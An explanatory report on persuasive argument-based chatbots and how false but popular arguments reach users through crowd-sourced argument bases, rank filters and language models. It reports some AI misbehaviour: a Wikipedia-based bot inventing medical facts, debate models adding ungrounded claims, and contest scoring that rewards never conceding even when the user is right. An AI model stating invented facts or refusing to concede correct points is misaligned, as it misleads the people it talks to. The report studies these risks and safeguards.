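# Persuasive AI chatbots and popular but false arguments: the risk and the safeguards

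## What an argument-based chatbot is, and how a popular argument can be false

An argument-based chatbot is a program that converses with a person by choosing or writing arguments for or against a position in response to what the person has just said. Many exist to persuade. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) lists some that argue about university fees, meat eating, COVID-19 vaccination, nuclear energy and cycling in the city, as well as others that explain medical advice or debate people.

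The arguments come from people. Some developers collect them from the public, who write and often vote on them. Others use a language model trained on what people write. Popular opinion is often wrong, and a chatbot that draws on it can present a false argument as fluently as a true one.

### Stored arguments and newly written ones

In one design, developers assemble an argument base, a collection of ready-made arguments, and the chatbot retrieves the one that best fits the user's last message. *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns* (Chalaguine and Hunter, 2020) describes a chatbot of this type that defends university fees. It finds the stored argument closest in wording to the user's own and answers with an objection to it. Researchers can write the arguments, software can extract them from documents, or the public can supply them through questionnaires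 and paid online tasks. Farag, Brand and colleagues (2023), in *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, took most of their chatbot's arguments from Kialo, a public debating website, and told participants that nobody had fact-checked the chatbot's statements.

The other design uses a large language model (a "model" for short) instead of a store. The model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its replies word by word, and the operator's instructions set it to argue for a particular position. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reproduces one such set of instructions. Under these instructions, the model must persuade the user that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for in-state tuition at state colleges. It must also converse like a normal human being and change its approach when one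 fails, for example by moving from stories to facts. The instructions include a few rebuttals to objections that users are likely to raise, but the model composes the rest.

The two designs can also work together, as in a program by Farag and colleagues that retrieves an argument from Kialo and then rewords it to suit the conversation. A person can check a whole argument base for false claims before any user sees it, but nobody can check a model's next argument in advance, because the model writes it only after the user has typed something.

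### Claims, arguments and attacks

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. An argument usually contains several claims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* defines the premises as the claims that serve as reasons for another claim, the conclusion. A counterargument denies a premise, the conclusion, or the inference from the premises to the conclusion.

Prakken, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, gives an example that shows all three ways to attack an argument. Peter, a professor of economics, says that reducing taxes increases productivity. Experts are usually right about their own field, so we conclude that he is right. An opponent might deny a premise by saying that Peter never said this, weaken the inference by saying that other economists disagree with him, or attack the conclusion by saying that productivity fell after the last tax cut. Most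 everyday arguments can be attacked in this way because their premises make the conclusion plausible without guaranteeing it.

Chalaguine and Hunter use the British dispute over university fees as their example. In shortened form, four of its arguments run as follows:

- A: Fees are necessary to keep the university running.
- B: High fees shut out students from poorer families.
- C: The government should pay for universities.
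- D: The government would then have to raise everyone's taxes, and it is unfair to charge people who do not go to university for a service they do not use.

B and C attack A, and D attacks C. An argument base that also records which arguments attack or support which others is called an argument graph. It has a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack. The mathematics comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which. In his theory, a group of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the group attacks every outside argument that attacks a member. B and D are accepted because nothing in the graph attacks them. C is rejected because D attacks it. A is also rejected, because D defends it against C but nothing defends it against B.

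The calculation does not check whether an argument is true. D is justified only because nobody has stored an objection to it. If a contributor adds E, which points out that people who never attended university still use the doctors and engineers who did, then D is defeated and C is justified again. A false argument therefore counts as justified if no contributor has answered it.

Two arguments can also both be true even if one attacks the other in such a graph. For example, fees may both keep the university running and shut out poorer students. The operator chooses which side the chatbot takes. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) builds two graphs from one pool of 146 arguments, one with the goal of abolishing the £9,000 fee and the other with the goal of keeping it. An argument that defends the goal in one graph typically attacks the goal in the other.

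### Popularity, persuasiveness, reasoning and accuracy

People may call an argument "good" because it is popular, persuasive, well reasoned or accurate. A popular, or crowd-endorsed, argument is one that many people have written, voted for or rated highly. An argument is persuasive to the extent that it changes people's stated beliefs or attitudes. It is well reasoned if its premises support its conclusion, and accurate if its claims are true.

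A popular claim can be false, as with the warning to wrap up or catch a cold. *The pervasiveness and policy consequences of medical folk wisdom in the U.S* reports two surveys in which 49% and 46% of Americans agreed that exposure to cold weather can cause a cold. Viruses cause colds in any weather, and there is little evidence that cold air does. People catch more colds in winter because they spend more time indoors. Repetition can also make a simple mistake common. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025) has seen people confuse the number of patients on health service waiting lists with the number of cases well over 50 times, although one patient can account for several cases.

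A persuasive argument often rests on something the listener has seen for herself. Parents watch their children eat cake at a party and then run wild, and conclude that sugar makes children hyperactive. Scientific American's *Don't be fooled* reports that two pediatricians, Rachel Vreeman and Aaron Carroll, searched the medical literature and found no such link. The children do run wild, but the party itself is a likelier cause. Philosophers have worried about the difference between persuading and being right since Plato's quarrel with the Sophists, the professional teachers of rhetoric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) notes that arguing can even make beliefs less accurate, when a seductive but faulty argument persuades someone.

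Good reasoning doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. For example, someone might argue that lightning never strikes the same place twice, that it struck this oak last year, and that the oak is therefore a safe shelter. Logicians would call this argument valid, because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. It is not sound, because a sound argument also needs true premises, and the first premise is false. Anyone who shelters under the oak because of this argument is in danger.

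Researchers who rate arguments for quality separate some of these properties. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) set out the most common taxonomy in the field, which has three parts: cogency (whether the premises are believable, relevant and sufficient), effectiveness (whether the argument persuades its audience) and reasonableness (whether it helps to resolve the disagreement). *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same division. The taxonomy does not list accuracy. Cogency comes closest because it concerns whether premises deserve belief, but the working definitions are looser than that. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) gives a simplified version in which reasons are acceptable if "they could be true", and sufficient if they would be enough to support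 the conclusion "assuming they are true". A rater who follows those definitions can give full marks to the argument about the oak. Romberg and colleagues add that judgements of quality have no single correct answer, because different people can rate the same argument differently and all have good grounds. That does not apply to factual premises such as the number of patients on a waiting list, which do have a correct answer.

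The most difficult case for any safeguard is a true conclusion supported by a false premise. Generations of parents have told children to wear a hat in the cold because half of the body's heat escapes through the head. The Cleveland Clinic's *Do You Really Lose Most of Your Body’s Heat Through Your Head?* (2021) recommends wearing a hat but rejects that figure. According to The Irish Times' *That's the Why*, the idea may come from military experiments in which the subjects wore polar survival suits but no hats, so much heat could escape only through the head. Any bare part of the body loses heat. Wearing a hat is still sensible, but a child who remembers the reason may decide that a coat matters less. A chatbot that argues for sensible behaviour can spread false beliefs this way, and a check on its conclusions alone would miss them.

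### What a fact-checker can and cannot settle

Evidence can settle only some of what an argument contains. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, use a traditional division from debating manuals. Propositions of fact describe the world, and evidence could in principle decide them. Propositions of value judge something as good, bad or important. Propositions of policy recommend a course of action. Arguments about policy normally mix the other two kinds, as *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, illustrates by splitting a policy argument into empirical, causal and value claims. The value premise is indispensable, and no amount of evidence can resolve it. The arguments about fees divide in the same way:

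| Argument | What evidence could settle | What evidence cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| A: fees keep the university running | Whether universities could cover their costs without fees | Whether universities on their present scale are worth the price |
| B: fees shut out poorer students | Whether fees stop poorer students from enrolling | How much equal access should count against other aims |
| C: the government should pay | Nothing, since it states no factual premise | Whose job it is to pay |
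| D: taxes would rise unfairly | Whether taxes would rise, and whether people who do not attend get no benefit | Whether it is fair to tax them for it |

Philosophers disagree about whether value judgements can be true. Fact-checkers do not need to take a side, because they have no evidence for or against such judgements. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has the rule "We don't check opinions", and Full Fact warns that some seemingly factual claims turn out to be opinions.

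A few words can determine whether a statement is a fact or an opinion. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) gives the example "Birmingham is small", which cannot be checked, whereas "Birmingham is small, compared to London" can be checked against population figures. Similarly, the "high fees" in argument B cannot be checked until someone says what they are high compared with. Some claims may be checkable in principle but not in practice. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) counts a claim as verifiable if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not the evidence is available or the claim is correct. "My cousin dropped out because of the fees" is verifiable by that definition, but a stranger could not look it up.

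Calling an argument false is therefore shorthand for saying that at least one of its factual claims is false. This shorthand doesn't cover paltering, which is misleading people with statements that are each true. Because speakers can mislead this way, PolitiFact also considers the impression a statement leaves.

### Accident, neglect and misuse

A false argument can reach a user without anyone intending it. For example, a contributor to an argument base might write that cold air causes colds because they believe it. Others who believe it vote for it, a developer loads the collection into a chatbot, and the chatbot repeats the argument to users who raise the subject. A language model can learn the same false claim from its training text.

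In deliberate misuse, an operator knows that the arguments are false and wants to spread them. A campaign might fill an argument base with invented arguments, organise votes for them, or instruct a model to make up statistics. In many other cases, an operator wants to persuade people but never asks whether the arguments are true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants the norms of argument to expose falsehood "whether intentional or unintentional", and he asks speakers to be non-negligent as well as sincere. An operator who sincerely believes in a cause may still be negligent if they don't check the facts.

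The user ends up with the same false belief whether the operator spreads it by accident or on purpose, but the remedies differ. An operator who does so by accident has good reason to install a filter and leave it on. One who does so on purpose will switch it off, so only a safeguard controlled by someone else, such as the model's supplier or the user, can help.

### Three questions for the evidence

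The seriousness of the risk depends partly on how often false arguments get through. A low error rate per claim can sound reassuring even when many conversations contain a falsehood. If one claim in a hundred is false and each conversation contains fifty claims, about 40% of conversations will contain at least one falsehood, assuming the errors are independent.

It also matters whether the false arguments persuade. A user may turn against fees without believing an invented figure that came up in the conversation, or may believe the figure and keep her old opinion. A study has to measure belief in the claim separately from support for the position, and include a comparison group to show what would have happened without the falsehood.

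The remaining question is which safeguards reduce the number of false arguments, and what drawbacks they have. Developers could let a chatbot use only the counterarguments that raters placed highest, have experts review the argument base, run automated fact-checks, instruct a model to keep to accurate claims, or help users judge what they read. Any of these might also remove true arguments, and a safeguard that removed most of a chatbot's arguments would make it safe mainly by limiting how much it could say.

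## Chatbots built from collected arguments: where accuracy is checked and where it is not

The chatbots that researchers built between 2020 and 2022 replied almost entirely with arguments that people had put into an argument base. Their accuracy depended on who supplied those arguments and on the rule for choosing a reply. Some developers took arguments from the public without checking them, while others had specialists write or review the replies. Systems from 2025 and 2026 add a language model that picks, rewrites or replaces the stored arguments, so checking the argument base may no longer cover everything the user reads.

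### A chatbot that defends university fees

Chalaguine and Hunter collected 1,288 arguments about British university fees from the public. These included counterarguments, replies to those counterarguments, and so on through five levels, with an average of three counterarguments per argument. An argument could enter the collection only if it contained a topic word such as "loan", "tax" or "job". This filter kept out irrelevant contributions, but it would have let through an invented figure about loans.

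To find the stored argument closest to the user's own, the program used a standard formula, cosine similarity, which treats two texts as lists of numbers, u and v. In the simplest version, the numbers count how often each word occurs:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction grows with the number of shared words, and the bottom corrects for length. If neither text repeats a word, the result is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts. It is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they contain the same words.

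Suppose a user types "fees shut out poor students". The stored sentence "high fees shut out students from poor families" contains all five of the user's words and has eight words in total, so it scores 5/√(5 × 8), or 0.79. "Fees do not shut out poor students" also contains all five but has only seven words, so it scores 5/√(5 × 7), or 0.85, and is the closer match even though it contradicts the user. Better ways of turning text into numbers make this mistake less often, but they still measure how similar the sentences are.

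When the program found a match, it replied with one of the stored arguments that attack it; otherwise, it used one of seven default arguments for keeping the fees. Members of the public had written these too, and Chalaguine and Hunter chose them by a crowd vote. In an average conversation, the chatbot gave 12 arguments, five from the graph and seven defaults. Unless the chatbot repeated itself, a typical user read all seven defaults. A crowd vote, which may or may not favour true arguments, therefore selected more than half of what the chatbot argued.

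The experiment compared two versions of the chatbot, each with 50 users on Facebook. The baseline version picked its counterargument at random from those that attacked the match. The strategic version classified the user's argument under one of five concerns, such as student finance, employment or fairness. It then chose a counterargument about the same concern, or a default if there was none. Users stated their view of the fees on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. With the strategic version, 23 users moved towards the chatbot's side and one moved away. With the baseline, four users moved towards the chatbot's side and five moved away.

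Both versions used the same graph and the same defaults. Choosing arguments that addressed the user's concern made the chatbot much more persuasive, even though the collection was no more accurate. Chalaguine and Hunter asked users whether they felt understood, the arguments were relevant and the chatbot had addressed their points. They did not ask whether users believed any particular claim, so the experiment can't show whether a false claim persuaded anyone.

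### How a false argument stays undefeated

Dung's calculation accepts any argument that nobody has answered, but storing a rebuttal may not stop a chatbot from using a false one. Suppose a graph contains three arguments:

- U: The government should pay for university.
- F: No country in Europe can afford free university.
- R: Public universities in Germany charge most students no tuition fees.

F attacks U, and R attacks F. F is false, and the calculation rejects it once somebody has added R.

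Adding R would not have stopped the fees chatbot from using F. The program replies to U with an argument that attacks U, and F still attacks U after R is added to the graph. R matters only if a user types something similar to R, and the program then looks for a counterargument to it. A user who has never heard of the German system would read F without a correction.

To fix this, a developer could make the program run Dung's calculation and withhold every rejected argument, but the calculation would accept all the arguments on the deepest level of a graph, true or false, because they have no stored counterarguments. In a five-level tree where each argument above the deepest level has three counterarguments, 81 of the 121 arguments are on the deepest level.

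### Argu-Bot and the arguments of a debating website

Farag and colleagues wanted people to think better of those who disagree with them, whether or not anyone changed their mind. Their chatbot, Argu-Bot, discussed veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination. Kialo, its main source, had fewer arguments about vaccination than about the other two topics, so the researchers added 108 from earlier work on vaccine chatbots and 479 written by participants in a study of anti-vaccination attitudes. The participants' arguments made up about a quarter of the 1,982 on vaccination.

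Before building the program, the researchers had five postgraduate students play the part of the chatbot. The students held 183 conversations with the argument base open. They used stored arguments in about two thirds of their replies and edited three quarters of those arguments. Argu-Bot learned from 123 of these conversations.

To choose an argument, Argu-Bot starts with BM25, a common search formula. BM25 gives a stored text more points for each word it shares with the conversation, especially if the word is rare in the collection, and makes an allowance for the text's length. The program then adds one point for each of the following that is true:

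- A human operator used the argument in the training conversations.
- The argument contains a word that the operators used as a search term.
- The argument shares words with the user's last message.

The bonus for arguments that the operators had used comes closest to a judgement of quality. Farag and colleagues assumed that those arguments were good, but they had told the operators to pick whatever best fitted the conversation, so a false argument that fitted would earn the same point as a true one.

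Neither this score nor the cosine similarity in the fees chatbot measures whether an argument is true. If a contributor changed "5%" to "50%" in a stored argument, both scores would normally stay the same unless the conversation contained one of those figures.

A language model rewords the chosen argument in several ways, and the program gives priority to versions that stay close to the original without repeating earlier replies. This limits what the model can invent, but it also preserves any mistake in the original.

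Farag and colleagues compared Argu-Bot with the human operators, a similar program that drew on Wikipedia, and a control chatbot that made small talk about holidays and weekends. Before and after the conversation, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether people on the other side had good reasons for their position. They also rated the conversation.

| | Human operators | Argu-Bot | Wikipedia-based bot | Small-talk control |
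|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with ratings | 120 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| Rated the other side's reasons higher afterwards | 35.8% | 24% | 28% | 12.2% |
| Average change in that rating | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| "Persuasive", out of 7 | 4.92 | 4.33 | 3.71 | 3.16 |
| "Knowledgeable", out of 7 | No rating | 5.32 | 4.45 | 3.06 |

Only the human operators did significantly better than the control at improving people's view of the other side's reasons. Argu-Bot and the Wikipedia-based bot did about equally well on that measure, but participants found Argu-Bot more persuasive and more knowledgeable, even though it used unchecked statements from the public.

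Wikipedia was probably the more reliable source, but the program that used it still made things up. In one conversation about COVID-19 vaccines, it called shingles the common cold and said that the typhoid vaccine came from a bacterium named "Streptococcus aureus". Shingles is a different disease, and typhoid vaccines target a kind of salmonella. The participant replied that they hadn't heard of this, and afterwards rated the other side's reasons more highly.

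A conversation with Argu-Bot had the same result. A participant said that vaccination was important, and the program answered that some people thought a vaccine made so quickly could not be safe and that its makers must have cut corners. The participant came away rating the reasons of unvaccinated people more highly, which was the aim of the experiment. But a false reason can raise this rating as easily as a true one.

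Whatever warnings achieve in general, the notice that nobody had fact-checked the chatbot's statements could not tell participants which ones to doubt.

### Arguments that experts wrote or checked

The 479 arguments from the public came from an experiment that mainly tested dialogues an expert had checked. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, recruited 716 British adults who had described themselves as against the vaccines or neutral about them. Each participant read four of 20 short dialogues, which answered common worries, such as whether the developers had rushed the vaccine. Half of the participants chose their dialogues, and the rest read a random selection.

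The text came from a French chatbot that Sacha Altay and colleagues had tested in 2021. Brand and Stafford translated it with software, proofread it, and updated it using official British sources. An independent epidemiologist then checked it. In Brand and Stafford's experiment, the share of participants who said they would refuse vaccination fell from 53% to 44%. In the French experiment, it had fallen from 36% to 29% among people who used the chatbot.

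The British figures have no comparison group that read nothing about vaccines, so some of the change may have come from asking people the same question twice. Brand and Stafford thought it unlikely that extreme answers had simply drifted back towards the average, because the participants most opposed to vaccination changed their intentions least. Most changes were small. Of the 93 people who became more willing, 62 went from "no" to "undecided" and only six from "no" to "yes".

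Choosing the dialogues made no difference. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found much the same for genetically modified food. Participants read rebuttals of the most common objections, either through a chatbot or all at once on a page. Both groups became much more favourable to the food than a control group did, with no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the page. Participants with the most negative views changed the most.

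These results suggest that a chatbot can still persuade people when it is limited to a fixed set of checked answers instead of free conversation. However, none of the experiments compared checked arguments with unchecked ones on the same subject, so they don't show whether removing false arguments makes a chatbot less persuasive.

VIRA, a vaccine chatbot from Johns Hopkins University and IBM, let users type freely but answered only with prewritten replies. *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) reports that medical and public health experts wrote and vetted several replies for each of 181 questions and worries. A program matched the user's message to one of these and sent one of the replies written for it, chosen at random. If the program was unsure of the match, it offered its three best guesses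 as a menu. The developers tied each reply to a question to keep the information accurate, and they warned anyone planning a version that writes its own replies to consider the consequences. VIRA held 8,088 conversations between July 2021 and May 2022.

Users could still get the wrong reply even though every reply had been vetted. The developers tested the matching program on questions that paid contributors had phrased in their own words. When the program found a match, it was correct 88% of the time, so about one reply in eight would have answered a question the user had not asked. For example, a correct statement about penicillin allergy could mislead someone who had asked about a different allergy.

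Fazzinga, Galassi and Torroni (2021), in *An Argumentative Dialogue System for COVID-19 Vaccine Information*, proposed using the argument graph as part of the check. They contrast their design with the fees chatbot, which aims to persuade and reacts only to the user's last message. In their design, experts build a graph that links facts about a user's health to the possible replies those facts support or attack. The program gives a reply only if the facts it has gathered support that reply and defeat everything in the graph that attacks it.

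In an example from Fazzinga and colleagues, a user with a latex allergy asks about getting vaccinated. The allergy supports one reply, but asthma or an earlier severe allergic reaction would rule it out, so the program asks about both before it answers. If the user has asthma, the program gives different advice and can explain why it rejected the original reply. These questions prevent advice that conflicts with something the user has not mentioned, but the program would not ask about a relevant illness that the experts had left out. Fazzinga and colleagues illustrated the design with a deliberately simplified graph and left the software for understanding users' messages to later work.

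### What expert review costs

The most obvious drawback is limited coverage. Brand and Stafford had 20 dialogues and VIRA had answers to 181 concerns, whereas Argu-Bot could draw on 5,384 arguments about veganism alone. Participants in the French and British vaccine experiments could only pick questions from a list. VIRA users could type anything, but if the experts had not foreseen a concern, VIRA matched it poorly or asked the user to choose from a menu.

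The number of texts to review also grows faster than the number of topics. *Chatbot-Delivered COVID-19 Vaccine Communication Message Preferences of Young Adults* (Weeks, 2022) reports that VIRA started with 100 concerns and up to four styles of reply for each, so there could be up to 400 texts. The styles included plain facts, facts with a sympathetic opening, appeals to conscience and jokes. In focus groups with 20 young adults and health workers, most people preferred a sympathetic opening followed by facts, and the jokes did not appeal to them. Experts therefore spent time on some replies that were of little use to the audience.

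Checked text also goes out of date. Brand and Stafford had to revise the French answers because of news about blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine. They told participants that experts had checked the information "as of May 12th 2021" and ran the experiment later that month. A chatbot that stayed online for a year would need repeated reviews. VIRA's users started asking about the Omicron variant and booster shots as these came into the news, and its staff had to keep adding questions and answers.

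Software could do only part of this work. Gretz and colleagues tried four automatic methods for finding the main concerns in each month's conversations, and the best method found about 45% of the concerns that VIRA's own matching program had identified.

An out-of-date answer may do more harm if it comes from a respected institution, because people who trust the institution have less reason to check it. Focus group participants told Weeks that they trusted the scientific messages because the chatbot came from Johns Hopkins. Nearly all of them had already had the vaccine, so people who refuse vaccination may not feel the same way.

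Expert review is also easier to organise for vaccines than for political disputes. An epidemiologist can assess most of what a vaccine chatbot needs to say. Economists could remove false figures from the fees graph, but they have no special authority on whether taxpayers should fund other people's degrees.

### Stored arguments and language models in 2025 and 2026

In newer systems, a language model often writes the reply, using the argument base as reference material. Touché, a yearly series of contests for argument software, set a debating task of this kind in 2025. According to *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025), entrants received about 300,000 arguments from some 1,500 debates. Their programs had to find relevant arguments and use them to contradict a simulated user for up to five turns.

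The organisers graded replies on four criteria adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. Under Grice's maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack evidence for. The organisers kept the name, but a reply passed on quality if it followed from the arguments that the program had retrieved. A reply would therefore pass if it faithfully repeated a false argument but fail if it corrected the argument with information the program had not retrieved.

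Few replies passed even this test. The winning entry, by Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar (2025), used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and scored 17% on quality. The same team's entry with GPT-4o scored 2%, and its entry with Claude Opus 4 scored 31%, the team's highest. A simple program that copied the best-matching stored argument scored 100%.

The scores for individual models are rough because software graded the debates. When the grading programs that entrants submitted passed a reply on quality, human judges agreed at most 20% of the time. However, the judges also found that most replies in a sample of debates were not properly grounded. A grading program that passed every reply was right in 24% of cases, so the judges had approved about a quarter of the sample. The models usually added their own material, and the contest did not measure whether it was true. Models released since then may keep closer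 to their sources.

The rules also discouraged a program from admitting that the user was right, because a reply had to oppose the user's position to pass on another criterion, relation. The organisers' presentation of the results, *Retrieval-Augmented Debating (RAD)* (Gohsen, Mirzakhmedova et al., 2025), lists "the earth is flat" among the claims that were too hard to argue and reports that some programs told the user "you are right". Training a chatbot to score well on this task would teach it not to concede, even when the user was right.

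*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a later system that divides the work in the same way. The organisers supply the retrieved arguments, and a language model writes the reply. The system outputs a list of arguments with the reply, so a reader could compare the two. The comparison would expose anything the model added, but not a false argument in the original collection.

Other recent work focuses on the structure of a debate. *ARGSBASE*, by Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026), lets a user deliberate with several language models at once. Another program moderates by assigning roles and managing turns, and the system keeps a running summary of agreements and open questions. CLEF's *Touché* page lists a task in which programs must decide whether an argument follows a valid pattern or commits a fallacy. The argument about sheltering from lightning under an oak has a valid pattern, so a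 program could classify it correctly and still miss the false premise.

ArgumentBot uses a language model in a more limited way. It joins online group discussions about whether doctors and hospitals should use AI, to raise arguments on either side that nobody has mentioned. For *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) asked 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society for their views and compiled a list of arguments from the answers. Two of the researchers wrote a short explanation of each argument. After two, five and eight minutes of discussion, the model compares the conversation with the list and picks a missing argument at random. It is instructed to present the argument with the explanation from the list.

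This design combines free conversation with a fixed set of claims that someone could check in advance. But Vuk and colleagues consulted the experts to make the list comprehensive, which is different from asking them to confirm each entry. One message to participants included the claim that "AI can offer more reliable performance in healthcare, unaffected by human limitations". Whether that is true depends on the system and the task, neither of which appeared in the message.

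In two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, the bot increased the number of different arguments people expressed. Groups in the first experiment averaged 16.2 arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it. Vuk and colleagues think some participants may have adopted the bot's arguments and others may have thought of new ones in response. If people do adopt the bot's arguments, a false entry on the list could spread through a group after a single message.

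Participants in the second experiment also rated discussions with most versions of the bot as less representative of different views. Vuk and colleagues suggest this may be partly because their list contains expert and mainstream ideas but no fringe opinions, so people who hold them may have felt left out.

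## Studies of crowd ratings: does a high rank mean that an argument is true?

Experts can review only a limited number of arguments, so some researchers have members of the public vote on a collection of counterarguments, and the chatbot uses only the top-ranked ones. This safeguard, a rank filter, makes a chatbot more accurate only if raters place false arguments lower than true ones, which depends largely on what the researchers ask them.

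### A vote on arguments against eating meat

In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) proposed a rank filter for a chatbot that encourages people to eat less meat. They asked 40 meat eaters why they ate it and grouped most of the answers into six popular arguments, such as "It tastes good". For each argument, ten meat eaters and ten vegetarians wrote a counterargument. Another ten vegetarians suggested ways to cut down and described good and bad consequences, either for the meat eater or for animals and the environment.

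Groups of 20 meat eaters and 20 vegetarians then read the counterarguments and selected the ones they found "best at communicating their message". The researchers ranked the counterarguments by votes. They wrote that using only the highest-ranked ones would keep inappropriate arguments out of the chatbot. However, they had not checked whether any of the counterarguments were true, and they warned that a popular argument might contain wrong information.

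A vote like this can remove insults, gibberish and irrelevant replies, but it gives raters no reason to check facts. For example, the researchers showed contributors a sample argument that eating less meat will lower your cholesterol. Raters can easily see that the sentence is clear, but whether it is true for a particular person depends on what they eat instead.

The result also depended on who voted. Vegetarians selected an average of 9.7 of the 20 counterarguments to each popular argument, while meat eaters selected 7.55. Chalaguine and colleagues suggest that the vegetarians were less sceptical because they already didn't eat meat. If so, some of the votes reflected agreement with the conclusion. A campaign that recruited raters from its own supporters would probably get high ratings for weak arguments.

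The vote was also a weak filter. The researchers say they kept the top three counterarguments of each type, but one version of the chatbot gave every user six good and six bad consequences that matched the user's main concern. Contributors had written only ten of each type, so this version must have used more than half of them. After one round of conversations with it, 28 of 50 users were more willing to eat less meat. A false argument that passed the vote would therefore have reached people who were open to persuasion.

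### How much a filter can remove

Suppose a collection contains 100 counterarguments, of which 20 are false, and 10% of the true ones reach the top list. Eight true arguments are then on the list. The share of false ones depends on how many of the 20 join them:

| False arguments that reach the list | Total on the list | Share of the list that is false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (4 of 20) | 12 | 33% |
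| 10% (2 of 20) | 10 | 20% |
| 5% (1 of 20) | 9 | 11% |

If raters ignore whether arguments are true, the list is as inaccurate as the whole collection. If they prefer false arguments, perhaps because these are more dramatic, the filter makes the chatbot less accurate.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of false arguments divided by the number of true ones:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (share of false arguments that pass / share of true arguments that pass)

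The odds that an argument in this collection is false start at 20/80, or 0.25. For only 1% of the filtered list to be false, a true argument would have to be about 25 times as likely to pass the filter as a false one. A stricter filter does not by itself make the list more accurate. If a developer kept 1% of both the true and the false arguments instead of 10%, the list would be shorter, but the same share of it would be false.

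The chance of encountering a false argument also grows with the number of arguments in a conversation. The meat chatbot gave each user 12 counterarguments. If 11% of a large collection were false and the chatbot picked 12 at random, about 76% of conversations would contain at least one false argument. Without the filter, 20% of the collection would be false, and 93% of conversations would contain at least one.

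### What the usual ratings measure

The best-known collection of rated arguments comes from IBM, which had built Project Debater, a program that debates people aloud. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. Paid members of the public wrote most of them and earned extra if their arguments scored well. Ten raters read each argument and said whether they would recommend that a friend use it, as it stands, in a speech on that side of the issue. The researchers told the raters to ignore their own opinions.

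The researchers turned the yes-or-no answers into a score between 0 and 1. They first gave each rater a reliability value based on how well that person's answers agreed with other people's. The score of an argument is then:

score = total reliability of raters who said yes / total reliability of all its raters

For example, if three raters have reliabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first two say yes, the argument scores 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. This weighting reduces the influence of careless raters, but it would also reduce the influence of a careful rater who often rejected false arguments that everyone else liked.

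Raters agreed with each other only slightly, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same people reached 0.83 when they said which side an argument was on. Small differences in score therefore mean little. Gretz and colleagues showed new raters pairs of arguments whose scores differed by 0.25 or less. Among the pairs they mostly agreed on, the new raters preferred the higher-scoring argument 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

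To find out what the scores reflected, three experts rated 100 of the arguments from 1 to 3 on ten aspects of quality. The top fifth of arguments did better than the bottom fifth on all ten. The gap was largest for whether the argument helped to settle the issue (0.72), followed by how well it would persuade (0.64). The aspects came from a taxonomy that Romberg and colleagues describe and that *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) also uses. The taxonomy's full list includes whether the premises are acceptable as true, so the scores may reflect truth to some extent, though less than they reflect relevance and persuasiveness.

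*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), which describes an earlier IBM collection, predicts that raters will reward efficient phrasing and be hard on obvious mistakes such as typos. A contributor might then lose votes for misspelling "tuition" but not for inventing a figure for student debt.

Researchers have since trained software to predict these scores, so arguments can be filtered by rank without people rating each one. Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2023), in *Conclusion-based Counter-Argument Generation*, used such software to select training data for a program that writes counterarguments. They took posts from ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, and kept only the comment with the highest predicted score under each post, even if it contained a false claim. They tested whether the program's counterarguments were relevant and took the opposite side, but not whether they were true.

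ChangeMyView also has its own ratings. A user posts an opinion and the reasons for it, and other users try to change the poster's mind. Readers can vote replies up or down for any reason. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" and explains why. Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, collected 5.8 million replies and found that about 1% had earned a delta.

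A delta is good evidence that an argument persuaded someone. But it usually records the judgement of one person, who may have been right before reading the reply and wrong afterwards. Luck and style also affect who gets one. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues studied posts that at least ten people had tried to rebut. The first two to reply were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Newcomers to the forum also did better when they replied early, so the advantage was not only due to experienced debaters replying first.

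Tan and colleagues also compared pairs of similar replies to the same post. The winning replies tended to use different words from the post, avoid intense language and include links. The links suggest that some posters care about evidence, although a link can lead to a bad source.

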